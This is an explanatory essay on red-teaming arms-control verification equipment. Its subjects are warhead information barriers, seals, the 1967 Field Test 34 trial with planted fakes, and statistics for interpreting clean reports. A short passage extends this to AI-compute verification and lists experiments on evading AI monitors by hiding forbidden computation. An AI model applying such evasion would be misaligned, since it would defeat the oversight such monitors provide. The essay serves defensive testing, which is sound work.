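# Red-Team Exercises for Testing Verification Technologies Against Determined Cheaters

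## What a red-team exercise is and what verification systems must withstand

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on a system. The red team tries to defeat the system as a real opponent would, then reports what worked so that the system's owners can repair the weakness or decide not to rely on it. Armed forces, banks and software companies all run such exercises. They are particularly useful in arms control, because the equipment that states use to check each other's compliance with a treaty (seals, cameras, radiation detectors) usually has to operate on the premises of the party that might be cheating. Proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would put monitoring equipment into data centres under similar conditions.

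Suppose two states have agreed to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. The host state wheels a sealed container into a room and declares that it holds a warhead. The other state's inspector may not open the container, or see an image or radiation spectrum of its contents, since either could reveal how the weapon works. An instrument beside the container takes a measurement, and a green light comes on.

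The light may be green because the declaration is true, or because the host has tampered with the instrument. The container may also hold a spoof, an object or signal made to pass as the genuine one, while the real warhead sits in a bunker elsewhere. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), a paper on checking warhead detectors, starts from the premise that the host has a strong incentive to cheat the measurement and secretly keep weapons. An honest host worries instead that the instrument may have revealed more to the inspector than the green light.

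An information barrier measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes one that the two countries designed together. A detector picks up gamma rays from the object, the electronics work out the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and the device reports a pass if the ratio is above an agreed threshold. It does not show the ratio itself, because a host may regard the exact make-up of its plutonium as secret.

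A pass from that device shows that weapons-grade plutonium is present, but not that the object is a warhead. A joint report by the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Britain on fifteen years of shared verification research describes two systems that check more. TRADS also checks for a minimum mass of plutonium, and TRIS compares the object's whole gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. If the host supplies a fake when the template is recorded, however, every later fake of the same design will match. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. One way around it is to take the template from a weapon that the inspector has reason to think is real, such as one mounted on a deployed missile. No single technology in the joint measurement campaigns could confirm every attribute that a host might declare.

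Even a sound measurement covers only one moment. The inspector also needs to know that the container measured on Monday is the one that reaches the dismantlement cell on Thursday, and that nobody opened it on the way. The records, tags, seals and cameras that establish this are called the chain of custody. Checking the seal alone is not enough, because someone could open a container through a loose bottom and leave the seal intact. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore treats the container, the seal and the means of attaching it as one system, and its inspectors must examine all three.

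Inspectors work under managed access, the negotiated rules that let them into a sensitive site while protecting its secrets. The host may script its answers, cover equipment, fix the route and forbid visitors from bringing their own devices. Each restriction has a legitimate reason, but each also removes something that might have helped the inspectors notice a spoof. In one British–Norwegian exercise, the inspectors knew so little about the room assigned to their detector that they could not rule out a rigged measurement.

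### Two demands on one instrument

*Information barriers and authentication*, a Los Alamos paper, reduces the requirements for an information barrier to two criteria. The barrier must not release classified information to the inspector, and the inspector must have good reason to believe that the unclassified output truly represents the classified input. The first criterion protects the host, and the second protects the inspector. Each has its own checking procedure, and the two procedures are easy to confuse.

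Authentication is the inspector's check that the equipment works as declared and that nobody has altered it to deceive. Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. The same detector has to pass both, and each check makes the other harder.

An inspector can check a detector more thoroughly before it measures its first warhead than afterward. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, lists the checks an inspector would like to make. The inspector buys parts anonymously, so that no adversary knows which ones to doctor. The inspector also picks units at random, takes some apart in a trusted laboratory, often destroying them, and X-rays others to compare them with a trusted copy. Once a detector has measured a warhead, it may hold secret data, and the host will not let it leave for the inspector's laboratory.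 Only trusted personnel may be alone with the equipment after the host has certified it. The inspector must then rely on seals and tamper-indicating enclosures to show that the detector is still the one that passed authentication, which is why Tolk wants the best available enclosures at this point.

The host has to check just as carefully for leaks of secret information. Secrets can escape through radio emissions, stray signals on a cable, sound or the timing of a measurement. If the instrument stops as soon as it has counted enough radiation, a short measurement suggests a strong source, even if the display shows only a green light. Closing such leaks means restricting what the inspector may observe, which leaves the inspector with less evidence for authenticating the instrument.

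This conflict affects the people in an exercise as well as the design of the equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a dispute in a US–British exercise of 2010 and 2011, which the Los Alamos scientists Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell later reviewed. The monitoring side assumed that it could authenticate equipment however it chose, without explaining itself. The host side expected an equal say, partly because a botched authentication could lead to a finding that an honest host had broken the treaty. The monitors found the host's questions controlling, and when they would not answer, the host began to doubt their sincerity. Both sides had a point, since a host that can veto authentication can protect a rigged device, but a host with no say may suffer for the monitors' mistakes.

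Joint design is the usual proposal for easing the tension. If both sides write the specification and understand every component, each has less to suspect. They still need to check the particular unit placed beside the container, because someone could have altered it in the factory or the storeroom even if both sides trust the design.

### What a red team adds to ordinary testing

Functional testing checks whether a device does what its specification requires. For a plutonium detector, this means presenting known plutonium and non-plutonium samples and checking that the indicator light is correct each time. Every instrument should undergo functional testing before it goes into service, but Tolk points out that this testing will miss a hidden switch, a concealed feature that makes an instrument give false answers when its maker wishes. A device with a hidden switch can pass every test and give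 false answers only in use, so even a thousand correct results can't distinguish it from one without the switch.

Red teaming starts from the point of view of the would-be cheater. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a course from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), defines it as "authorized, adversary-based assessment for defensive purposes". "Authorized" separates the red team from a real intruder, and "defensive" means that the findings are used to improve defenses. The main part of the definition is "adversary-based", which means that the assessment takes account of the motives, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means of one or more adversaries. The method is still in use, and Sandia lists it among its formal ways of assessing systems.

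In an expert review, a reviewer reads the source code and circuit diagrams and looks for mistakes, whoever might exploit them. A red team looks for ways an adversary could achieve a goal through the system. For example, a reviewer may report that a cable is unshielded, while a red team has to ask whether this host, with these means, could use the cable to turn the light green. Some red teams do this without ever touching a device. Robbins and colleagues count eight kinds of red teaming, including "analytical" teams that work out possible attacks mathematically and "design assurance" teams that can begin with early design documents, before the system is built.

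In a rehearsal, the participants practise a procedure to find out whether it can be carried out. They learn, for example, whether the seals fit the containers, how long the paperwork takes and what the fire regulations forbid. Many of the arms control exercises on record are mainly rehearsals, and they have uncovered plenty of practical problems. But if nobody in an exercise tries to cheat, its success is little evidence that the procedure would withstand cheating.

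Some trials fall in between. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2005, American and British experts measured objects without knowing what they were. They then received treaty-style declarations and had to judge whether their measurements were consistent with each one, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. They learned what the objects were only afterwards. Blind measurement keeps the testers' expectations from biasing their judgments. It becomes a red-team exercise when someone chooses or builds the objects to deceive the testers.

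Red teaming is not always worth the money. Robbins and colleagues advise against it where an attack would have negligible consequences, where the owners already know what is wrong, where checking compliance with a standard is enough, or where the organisation is "not prepared for an extreme answer". The last warning is relevant to a government that has already announced its treaty. They also advise against having developers attack their own product. People find what they look for, and few enjoy reporting that their own design is bad.

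### Threat model, scope and referees

The Sandia course returns repeatedly to the question "Secure from whom?" A threat model is a written answer to that question, describing what the cheater wants, knows, can reach and can spend. The cheater facing a burglar alarm might be an amateur with a crowbar and ten minutes, but for the sealed container it is a state that owns the building, employs the escorts, has its own weapons physicists and can prepare for years. The state also knows the instrument's design as well as the inspector does, because Tolk's principles for trustworthy equipment require open source code and full documentation. The defence therefore cannot depend on keeping the detector's workings secret.

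A red team's task depends heavily on the threat model. A host that can get into the room but not inside the detector has to deceive it from outside, with a spoof. A host that helped manufacture the detector can try a hidden switch. For certification, the adversary is instead an inspector who wants to steal warhead secrets. Tolk expects every party to a regime to run its own vulnerability assessment, which makes sense because the parties fear different things.

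The scope of a red-team exercise is the set of targets, methods and time the team is allowed, and it depends heavily on budget. In the Sandia course, the cost of an assessment rises with factors such as the number of adversaries to model, the number of experiments and the complexity of the target, so a tight budget tends to mean fewer modeled adversaries and fewer attempts. Robbins and colleagues also note that red teams working in realistic field conditions usually have less time to prepare than real adversaries would. Readers therefore need to consider the scope of an exercise when interpreting a report of no successful attacks.

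The control team writes the scenario, knows what is really in the containers, and enforces the rules. The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, proposed a permanent body of this kind called the "White Team". A standing red team would research ways in which treaty partners might evade monitoring, and the White Team would referee, for instance by deciding how much technology and knowledge of American systems to credit to the imagined adversary. If it assumes a backward opponent, the exercise will produce reassuring results. The term "control team" is used differently in other fields. In the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a standard for red-team tests on live financial systems, the control team manages the test from inside the organisation under attack.

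### Two ways to be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a verification system performs. Detection probability is the chance that it catches a given act of cheating. The false alarm rate is how often it flags honest behaviour as cheating. Raising the detection probability usually raises the false alarm rate too. For example, if the two sides raise the threshold on the plutonium barrier, fewer fakes will pass, but more genuine warheads will fail.

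Neither the detection probability nor the false alarm rate has to be perfect. One example of inspection effort in the IAEA's glossary is checking fresh reactor fuel with a 50 per cent probability of detecting gross defects, which are roughly items missing most of their declared material. The same probability can be enough to catch a host that cheats several times. If a host swaps five warheads for fakes and each fake has an independent 50 per cent chance of being caught, the chance that all five go undetected is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. False alarms add up in the same way. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and 200 honest containers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so a treaty needs a procedure for handling alarms. The Defense Science Board calls verification a political judgment to which monitoring contributes, and an alarm is evidence for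 that judgment but does not settle it.

The first calculation assumes independence, which is reasonable for random errors such as statistical noise in a detector, but not for an adaptive attacker who studies the defence and changes method in response. Suppose the host has found a spoof with a 50 per cent chance of exploiting a blind spot in the instrument. If it works, it works on all five containers, so the chance of escaping detection altogether is 50 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and more measurements with the same instrument will not reduce it.

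Norway and the United Kingdom tested their information barrier on internationally recognised plutonium standards and used the results to estimate its error rates in a laboratory setting. Those estimates are useful, but nobody had prepared the samples to deceive the device. The detection probability that matters to a treaty is the one against the best spoof a determined host can make, and nobody can learn anything about that probability unless someone tries to make such a spoof.

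These attempts differ a good deal in method, as the table shows. In the AI cases, the host runs a data centre and declares what its chips have computed. The inspector may rely on attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement of what it is and what it is running, or on recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check whether it gives the recorded output.

| Kind of test | Question it answers |
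|---|---|
| Trials with planted fakes | Do inspectors notice false items among genuine ones? |
| Role-played warhead inspections | Can inspectors reach a sound judgement while the host guards its secrets? |
| Searches of seals, instruments and chips | Can an attacker open or rig the equipment unnoticed, for example with a hardware trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuit)? |
| Studies of hidden nuclear tests | How large an explosion could a state conceal? |
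| Full-scale rehearsals of test ban inspections | Can a team in the field find the evidence within the treaty's rules? |
| Public contests to break cryptographic designs | Does a published design hold up when anyone may attack it? |
| Bug bounties and hacking contests | What do outsiders find in real hardware when there is a reward? |
| Evasion experiments on AI monitors | Can a developer disguise or hide a forbidden computation? |
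| Attacks on complete AI verification installations | Do the parts still protect each other once somebody has put them together? |

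## What can be concluded when a red team finds nothing

Any of these tests can end in a clean report, in which the red team records no successful attack. Suppose a team spends two weeks trying to get a fake past the plutonium detector described earlier and never succeeds. The inspector's government must then decide how far to trust the detector's green light, and those two weeks of failed attempts are most of its evidence.

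If a red team fails to fool the detector, either no attack exists or the team missed one. A success is easier to interpret. If the team turns the light green with a fake in the container, the detector has a weakness, and later failed attempts would not change that. Herley (2016) concludes more generally in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that watching somebody break a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since a successful attack may still lie ahead.

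When a red team finds no weakness, that is some evidence that the technology has none. The evidence is stronger the more likely the team was to find a weakness if one existed, so a thorough search that finds nothing is more informative than a cursory one.

### Updating on a clean report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has a flaw the cheater could use. Let d be the probability that the team would find such a flaw if there is one. Assume also that the team never reports an attack that doesn't work. A sound system then always gets a clean report, and a flawed one gets a clean report with probability 1 − d. After a clean report, the probability that a flaw exists is

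p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 50 of 100 detectors have a flaw, a red team that finds a flaw 60 per cent of the time will catch 30 of the flawed detectors and miss 20. It will write 70 clean reports, 50 for sound detectors and 20 for flawed ones, so about 29 per cent of its clean reports will be wrong. A weaker team that finds a flaw only 20 per cent of the time will miss 40 of the 50 flawed detectors. Of its 90 clean reports, 40 will be wrong, or about 44 per cent, which is only slightly below the 50 per cent chance of a flaw before the test.

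| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a clean report, if the team finds 20% of flaws | If it finds 60% | If it finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 31% |

The bottom row matters because a high starting probability is often realistic. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. For a new system of that sort, the probability of a flaw would still be 78 per cent after a clean report from a team that finds 60 per cent of flaws.

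Both p and d are partly guesswork, and two governments may choose different numbers. But even rough estimates let negotiators compare the value of another safeguard with the value of another round of testing. This comparison is useful because, if no test can prove a system secure, a cautious negotiator can always ask for one more seal or camera. Herley points out that no observation could ever show the extra measure to be unnecessary, so safeguards accumulate and nobody has grounds for removing any.

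### Counting failed attempts

Even if a detector has rejected all 300 spoofs that a red team tried, the count alone does not show that the chance of a successful spoof is small.

Medicine has a formula for interpreting a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had performed an operation many times without a disaster and were inclined to report a complication rate of zero. Under this rule, if something has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the highest true rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events. If the rate is r, the chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact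 version in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. For 300 cases the limit is about 1 per cent.

Error-free tests are good evidence that honest errors are rare. If a detector measures 300 genuine items, chosen to be typical of those it will measure under the treaty, and raises no false alarm, the inspector can reasonably put the false alarm rate below about 1 per cent. This inference works because nobody is choosing the items to cause errors.

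The rule of three limits only the average success rate across the methods a red team sampled from, and a cheating host has no reason to use an average method. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a spoof and exactly one works. A red team that tests 300 designs at random has a 70 per cent chance of missing it. If it does, it will conclude from the rule of three that fewer than 1 per cent of the designs work, which is true, since the real figure is 0.1 per cent. But a host that builds its own copy of the detector can try designs in private until it finds the one that works, then use only that design and succeed every time.

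The count of 300 may also be inflated. If the team tried 150 variations of each of two ideas, the result is closer to two trials than to 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests that medical reviewers who see "zero events" ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals with the number of patients, but thoroughness matters more for a red team.

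### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

A second team can help show how thorough the first one was. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a monitoring system, and another team, working separately, finds 10, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a third of all the flaws, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

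The organisers can also plant flaws and use them in place of the first team's list. *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), a chapter in a textbook by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, gives the example of a tester who finds 70 of 100 errors planted in a program, plus 70 that nobody planted. The tester has probably caught about 70 per cent of the real errors too, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. Planting also helps readers interpret a clean report. The overlap method has no data when two teams both find nothing, but a team that finds 70 of 100 planted flaws and no real ones still provides an estimate of d.

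Both methods tend to underestimate what remains. The two-team estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team finds 8 of the easy flaws and 2 of the hard ones. Each team's list then has 10 entries, about 6 or 7 of which appear on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 15 flaws when there are actually 60. A large overlap may therefore mean only that both teams found the easy flaws first, not that they have found nearly all the flaws.

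The extreme case is a blind spot that both teams share. If neither team has anyone who understands radiation detectors, or if the rules forbid both to open the casing, any number of flaws could go undetected without changing the estimate. Planted flaws have a similar weakness, because people can plant only the kinds of flaws they have thought of. The chapter warns that reality "will almost always be worse" than the calculation suggests. The formula can also give too high a total when two teams divide the system between them, because they will find few of the same flaws.

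Anderson estimated that about three dozen errors of substance remained in the first edition of the textbook, based on the errors that different reviewers had found in drafts. Seven years and 25,000 copies later, 16 had been found, and Anderson guessed that about 15 more remained. Nobody can say whether the original estimate was too high or the readers were not looking hard enough.

### Why more testing may not be enough

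A defender may not be able to overcome these problems through effort alone. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an example in which the defender has ten thousand times as many testing hours as the attacker and still loses.

In the example, a product as large as the Windows operating system has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can do only 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to protect the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and he gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

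With a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, testers find one bug per thousand hours. After a year Paddy has found 1 and Brian has found 10,000. Brian has found only 1 per cent of the million, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1 per cent. (The 2008 chapter gives these figures. The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which do not follow from its own inputs.) Even if Brian could raise the effort to 100 million hours a year, after ten years he would have only a 63 per cent chance of having found any given bug, and Paddy would by then have found about ten. Brian fails if he misses even one bug that Paddy finds.

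The result depends heavily on the size of the system, and Anderson gives three ways the defender might avoid it. Perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, though Paddy can make up for that by recruiting a hundred helpers. Perhaps many bugs have a common cause, so that one repair removes them all. Or the designers can keep the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs. The third is the most promising for treaty instruments, because an information barrier that works out one ratio and switches on one light can be far simpler than Windows. Suppose a simple detector has only ten bugs, and a tester needs a million hours on average to find each one. Brian, with 10 million hours of testing, would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing any given bug, and Paddy, with 1,000 hours, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one.

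The calculation also assumes that testers find bugs at random and that the bugs are independent. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes a case in which the second assumption failed badly. Banks had relied for some 20 years on special processors to protect the PINs of cash machine users, and few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The 20 years without a published attack were weak evidence of security because hardly anyone had been trying to break the processors.

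### What the rules leave out

Brian could look anywhere, but real red teams work within a scope, which limits what a clean report can show. Suppose again that the chance of a flaw is 50 per cent, and that any flaw has a 40 per cent chance of lying in parts of the system the team may not touch. A team that finds 60 per cent of the flaws within its scope then finds only 36 per cent of flaws overall (0.6 × 0.6). A clean report lowers the probability of a flaw to 39 per cent, instead of the 29 per cent it would reach if the team could look anywhere. Even a team that never missed a flaw within its scope could bring the probability no lower than 29 per cent.

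Such gaps arose in American weapons tests, usually for sensible reasons. GAO found that testers in one case could not attack a contractor's corporate networks, although the weapon system used them. In another, security concerns kept the team off classified networks. Some tests had to simulate a weapon's links to other systems. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts, and they generally left out industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines.

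Most assessments were also short, lasting from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Officials told the auditors that a determined adversary could spend months or years. Teams in a hurry look for the easiest way in and stop there, so readers learn little about the harder routes even from a report full of successful attacks. A rule of thumb from safety engineering is that the reliability of large systems grows roughly in line with the hours of testing, so achieving a million hours between failures requires at least a million hours of testing. By that rule, 41 hours of failed attacks would be some reason to expect the system to survive another few dozen hours of similar attack, but very little reason to expect it to survive three years.

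The access a red team is given can change what it finds. One weapon system in the GAO review kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but not insiders, who had accounts on it, or "near-siders", who had no account but could get physically close, as a visitor touring a warship might. A team restricted to remote attacks could have honestly reported finding nothing wrong with that system. The same restriction would be much worse in a test of a treaty instrument, because the instrument stands on the host's premises. Some chip makers nevertheless exclude physical attacks from those they say their products resist.

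How much the team should know in advance is more controversial. Several American programme officials complained that testers had received more design information and access than a real enemy would have, which made their successes unrealistic. Testing organisations and the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that real adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that inside information partly makes up for those limits. The officials' objection has some force when a team has used a password that no enemy could obtain, but almost none when the team is playing a treaty host, which would have the design documents anyway. When a team finds nothing, generous access is clearly better, because a well-informed team's failure is more informative than an ignorant team's.

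### Do public contests prove anything?

Companies sometimes offer a prize to anyone who can break their product and then advertise that nobody has claimed it. In the cryptography newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) calls such contests "a terrible way to demonstrate security" and gives three reasons.

The rules of code-breaking contests are usually unfair to attackers. In serious analysis, attackers know everything about a cipher except the key, and any weakness they find counts as a result. In a typical contest, they get one encrypted file, aren't told the encryption method, and can win only by decrypting the text. The designers of a cipher called FEAL ran a contest of this kind in the mid-1980s, and nobody won. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods.

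No one knows how much work went into the attempts either. Ten people who each spent 100 hours may all have tried the same thing, or may have had no relevant skill. The prizes are also too small to attract competent analysts. At $125 an hour, Schneier's conservative rate for such an analyst in 1998, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, and someone else may win it first.

In effect, all three complaints are that d is low or cannot be known. That seems right for a contest like FEAL's. If the entrants had a 5 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, their failure lowers a 50 per cent probability of a flaw to 48.7 per cent. Schneier says that an unbroken contest proves nothing, which is fair for a change that small.

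Schneier does not apply this argument to every open challenge. In the same essay he praises the company RSA's factoring challenges, because mathematicians were already interested in the problem, and the competition to choose the American encryption standard AES, in which everyone could study the full designs. He prefers to judge a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it has received, and by that measure repeated attacks by well-funded and fully informed teams ought to count for a good deal. If each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw when one exists, and the teams miss independently of one another, three clean reports reduce the probability of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent, and five reduce it to 1 per cent.

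But teams whose members read the same papers and attend the same conferences are unlikely to be fully independent. If one flaw in ten is of a kind that no current team knows how to look for, no number of clean reports can bring the probability of a flaw below about 9 per cent. This is one reason cryptographic designs have sometimes been broken after years of expert review. A sixth team that works like the first five would add very little, and the sponsors would do better to hire people with different training or give the next team access that the others lacked.

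### What a report must state

"No successful attacks" is a usable result only if the reader knows what the team was trying to do, how hard it tried and what it could not try. The red team's report has to begin with the threat model and the exact version of the equipment. It also has to define success, since a team that set out to steal a detector's secrets may never have tried to make it give a false green light.

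European certification of secure hardware already has a way to describe an attacker's effort. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires, the knowledge of the design and samples of the device the attacker needs, and the window of opportunity. Evaluators score each factor twice, once for working out the attack and once for repeating it on another device from written instructions, then add the two totals. Scoring these stages separately suits arms control, where a host might spend years on its first successful spoof and very little time on the next fifty.

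A red team that found nothing can describe its work under the same headings, listing the hours spent, the team's skills, the tools and documents used, and the number of working units it had. It should give the actual figures and not just the points, because the top category for time is "more than one month", which the document counts as 180 hours of work. A five-week attack and a five-year attack therefore get the same score. That may be adequate for a payment terminal, but a state can spend years on an attack.

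The report should also list what the rules excluded, which attacks failed, and why each one failed. A failed attack is reassuring if the detector's physics ruled it out, but not if the team ran out of time. The list would help a cheater, so the parties may have to restrict who reads it, but a government relying on the result needs to see it. If the organisers planted flaws, the report should state how many the team found. Robbins and colleagues suggest asking a red team how it, or another team, could reproduce its results, and the question is just as useful when the team fails to break in.

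Finally, the report needs a date and some indication of when it will expire. Owners change equipment and do not always make the repairs they promise. GAO cites a weapon system on which only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities had been corrected by the next test. Attack methods also improve, even if the equipment stays the same. According to *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a later version of Anderson's chapter, a modern angle grinder can open bank vaults in much less than the ten minutes they are certified to resist. Test laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American ones have seemed reluctant to, perhaps for fear of lawsuits.

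## Trials in which inspectors face planted fakes

Planted fakes can show how thorough inspectors are, just as planted flaws do for a red team. The control team mixes genuine items with fakes and keeps a list of which is which. The inspectors examine each item and call it real or fake without seeing the list. Comparing their calls with the list gives estimates of the detection probability and the false alarm rate.

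Trials need to report both the share of fakes that inspectors miss and the share of genuine weapons they call fake, because inspectors who call everything fake will never miss one. The overall percentage of correct calls can also mislead. If a batch holds ten genuine weapons and eight fakes, an inspector who calls everything genuine without looking will be right 56 per cent of the time.

### Field Test 34

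The United States ran a trial of this kind in 1967 with real nuclear weapons. It had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000, with each country destroying weapons to supply the material. Before inviting Soviet inspectors, American officials wanted to know whether a demonstration would convince them and how many secrets it would reveal. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported the results in *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development* (von Hippel, 1990) recounts that the agency largely declassified the report after a freedom of information request.

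Field Test 34 ran from June to October at four plants. Pantex in Texas took the weapons apart and burned their explosives, Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of the rest. The organisers presented 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, in four identical batches of 18. The 26 inspectors, all but one of them serving military officers, trained for ten days and worked in teams of two or four. They spent about 25 minutes on each weapon.

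The four kinds of fake were a practice bomb, a mock artillery shell, an altered training bomb and a training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile. Each contained some nuclear material, because a cheating host that kept its real weapons would still have to hand over material from somewhere. The designers expected inspectors to expose the first three at successively higher levels of access, and the Hawk warhead to go undetected at every level.

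Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to doubt it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) compares this rule to "innocent until proven guilty".

| What inspectors could do (each level adds to the one above) | Fakes caught | Genuine weapons called fake | Classified items exposed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 3% | 15% | 34 |
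| Look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Study X-ray plates | 62% | 5% | 112 |

At the lowest level, inspectors called 15 per cent of the genuine weapons fake but only 3 per cent of the fakes, so a call of "fake" was evidence that the weapon was real. Only 48 per cent of their calls were correct, fewer than if they had called every weapon real. The agency attributed many of these calls to guessing.

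Inspectors using X-rays were about twelve times as likely to call a weapon fake when it was fake as when it was genuine, so their accusations were useful evidence. But they still missed more than a third of the fakes, and no team at any level identified all 18 weapons in a batch correctly. Scores ranged from 7 to 17. The percentages for particular levels are rough because each comes from only a few teams. At the third level, two-man teams caught 31 per cent of the fakes and four-man teams caught 75 per cent, while with X-rays both caught 62 per cent.

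The agency later gave the same data on paper to five teams from the nuclear laboratories. The teams caught 58 per cent of the fakes from the X-ray information, so specialists did no better than the officers. They identified every weapon correctly only when they were also given what inspectors would learn from watching the complete disassembly. Even then, some were only 99 per cent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force, because an error too small to see in a critical dimension could weaken the explosion.

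### The price of detection in secrets

Classification specialists followed the inspectors and listed every secret exposed to them. Just counting the secrets would give equal weight to a radar frequency and the design of a hydrogen bomb, so the agency also asked anonymous weapons experts to score how much the information from each level of access would be worth to a foreign state. The average scores were 9 for the outside of the weapons, 18 with open doors and Geiger counters, 27 with the radiation instruments, 97 with X-rays and 445 with complete access.

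The agency plotted these scores against the share of correct calls, averaged over the officers and the laboratory teams. Going from the lowest level to the third raised accuracy from 53 to 71 per cent and lost about one point of secrecy for each percentage point gained. X-rays raised accuracy to 80 per cent, with about eight points of secrecy lost per percentage point, and complete access raised it to 100 per cent, with about 17 lost per percentage point. The exact figures don't mean much, because a few evaluators gave complete access extremely high scores, but the first gains in detection clearly required giving up far less secrecy than the last.

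Many of the secrets came from the buildings rather than the weapons. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified on their own. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with standard tools and masked weapon surfaces would expose one classified item at the lowest level of access and five at the third level, but 59 if the inspection included X-rays.

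The agency advised governments to restrict inspectors to the outside of the weapons if secrecy came first, and to give them complete access if they wanted to be reasonably certain. It did not recommend the third level, although that looks like the best compromise, since inspectors there caught about half the fakes. Its caution is understandable, because nobody had tested whether inspectors would catch as many fakes in a plant designed to hide things from them.

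The inspectors did even worse when they analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories. Staff there falsified 187 sample operations by switching materials or rigging the equipment, and the inspectors caught seven. The agency called this 4 per cent detection rate "a substantial risk for the evader", which seems overstated. The inspectors caught most of the seven after rigged equipment broke down or staff made a mistake, such as a technician's careless remark in front of them, and the hosts corrected these problems along the way. The final team, three professional scientists from the company that ran the Y-12 plant, caught none of the 12 falsifications it faced. The agency concluded that inspectors must control the laboratory themselves.

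Weighing everything was not an adequate substitute, because one team's records for a batch were wrong by 800 pounds. The error was only about 3 per cent of the batch's weight, but it equalled 93 per cent of the weight of the fissile material recovered from the batch.

### Comparing a suspect with a known warhead

The inspectors of 1967 had to decide whether an object looked like a nuclear weapon. With template matching, the approach of the TRIS system, inspectors have the easier task of checking whether it matches a weapon already known to be genuine. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Brian Anderson, Hugh Beach and colleagues, 2012) describes how a US study of 1996–97 proposed to make the template. The host would assemble several objects of one declared type, and the inspectors would choose a few to measure. A computer would check that the objects' radiation spectra agreed and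 store the average under two locks, without showing the spectra to either side. The study warned that similar warheads, such as those of the Trident I and Trident II missiles, might be hard to tell apart.

A template is a secret, and either side could rig the computer that holds it, so two groups of physicists have tried to make the comparison without recording the secret. Their methods must catch two kinds of fake, which the physicists call hoaxes. An isotopic hoax replaces the valuable nuclear material with something cheaper of similar shape. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in a form that would not work as a weapon.

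### The zero-knowledge neutron test

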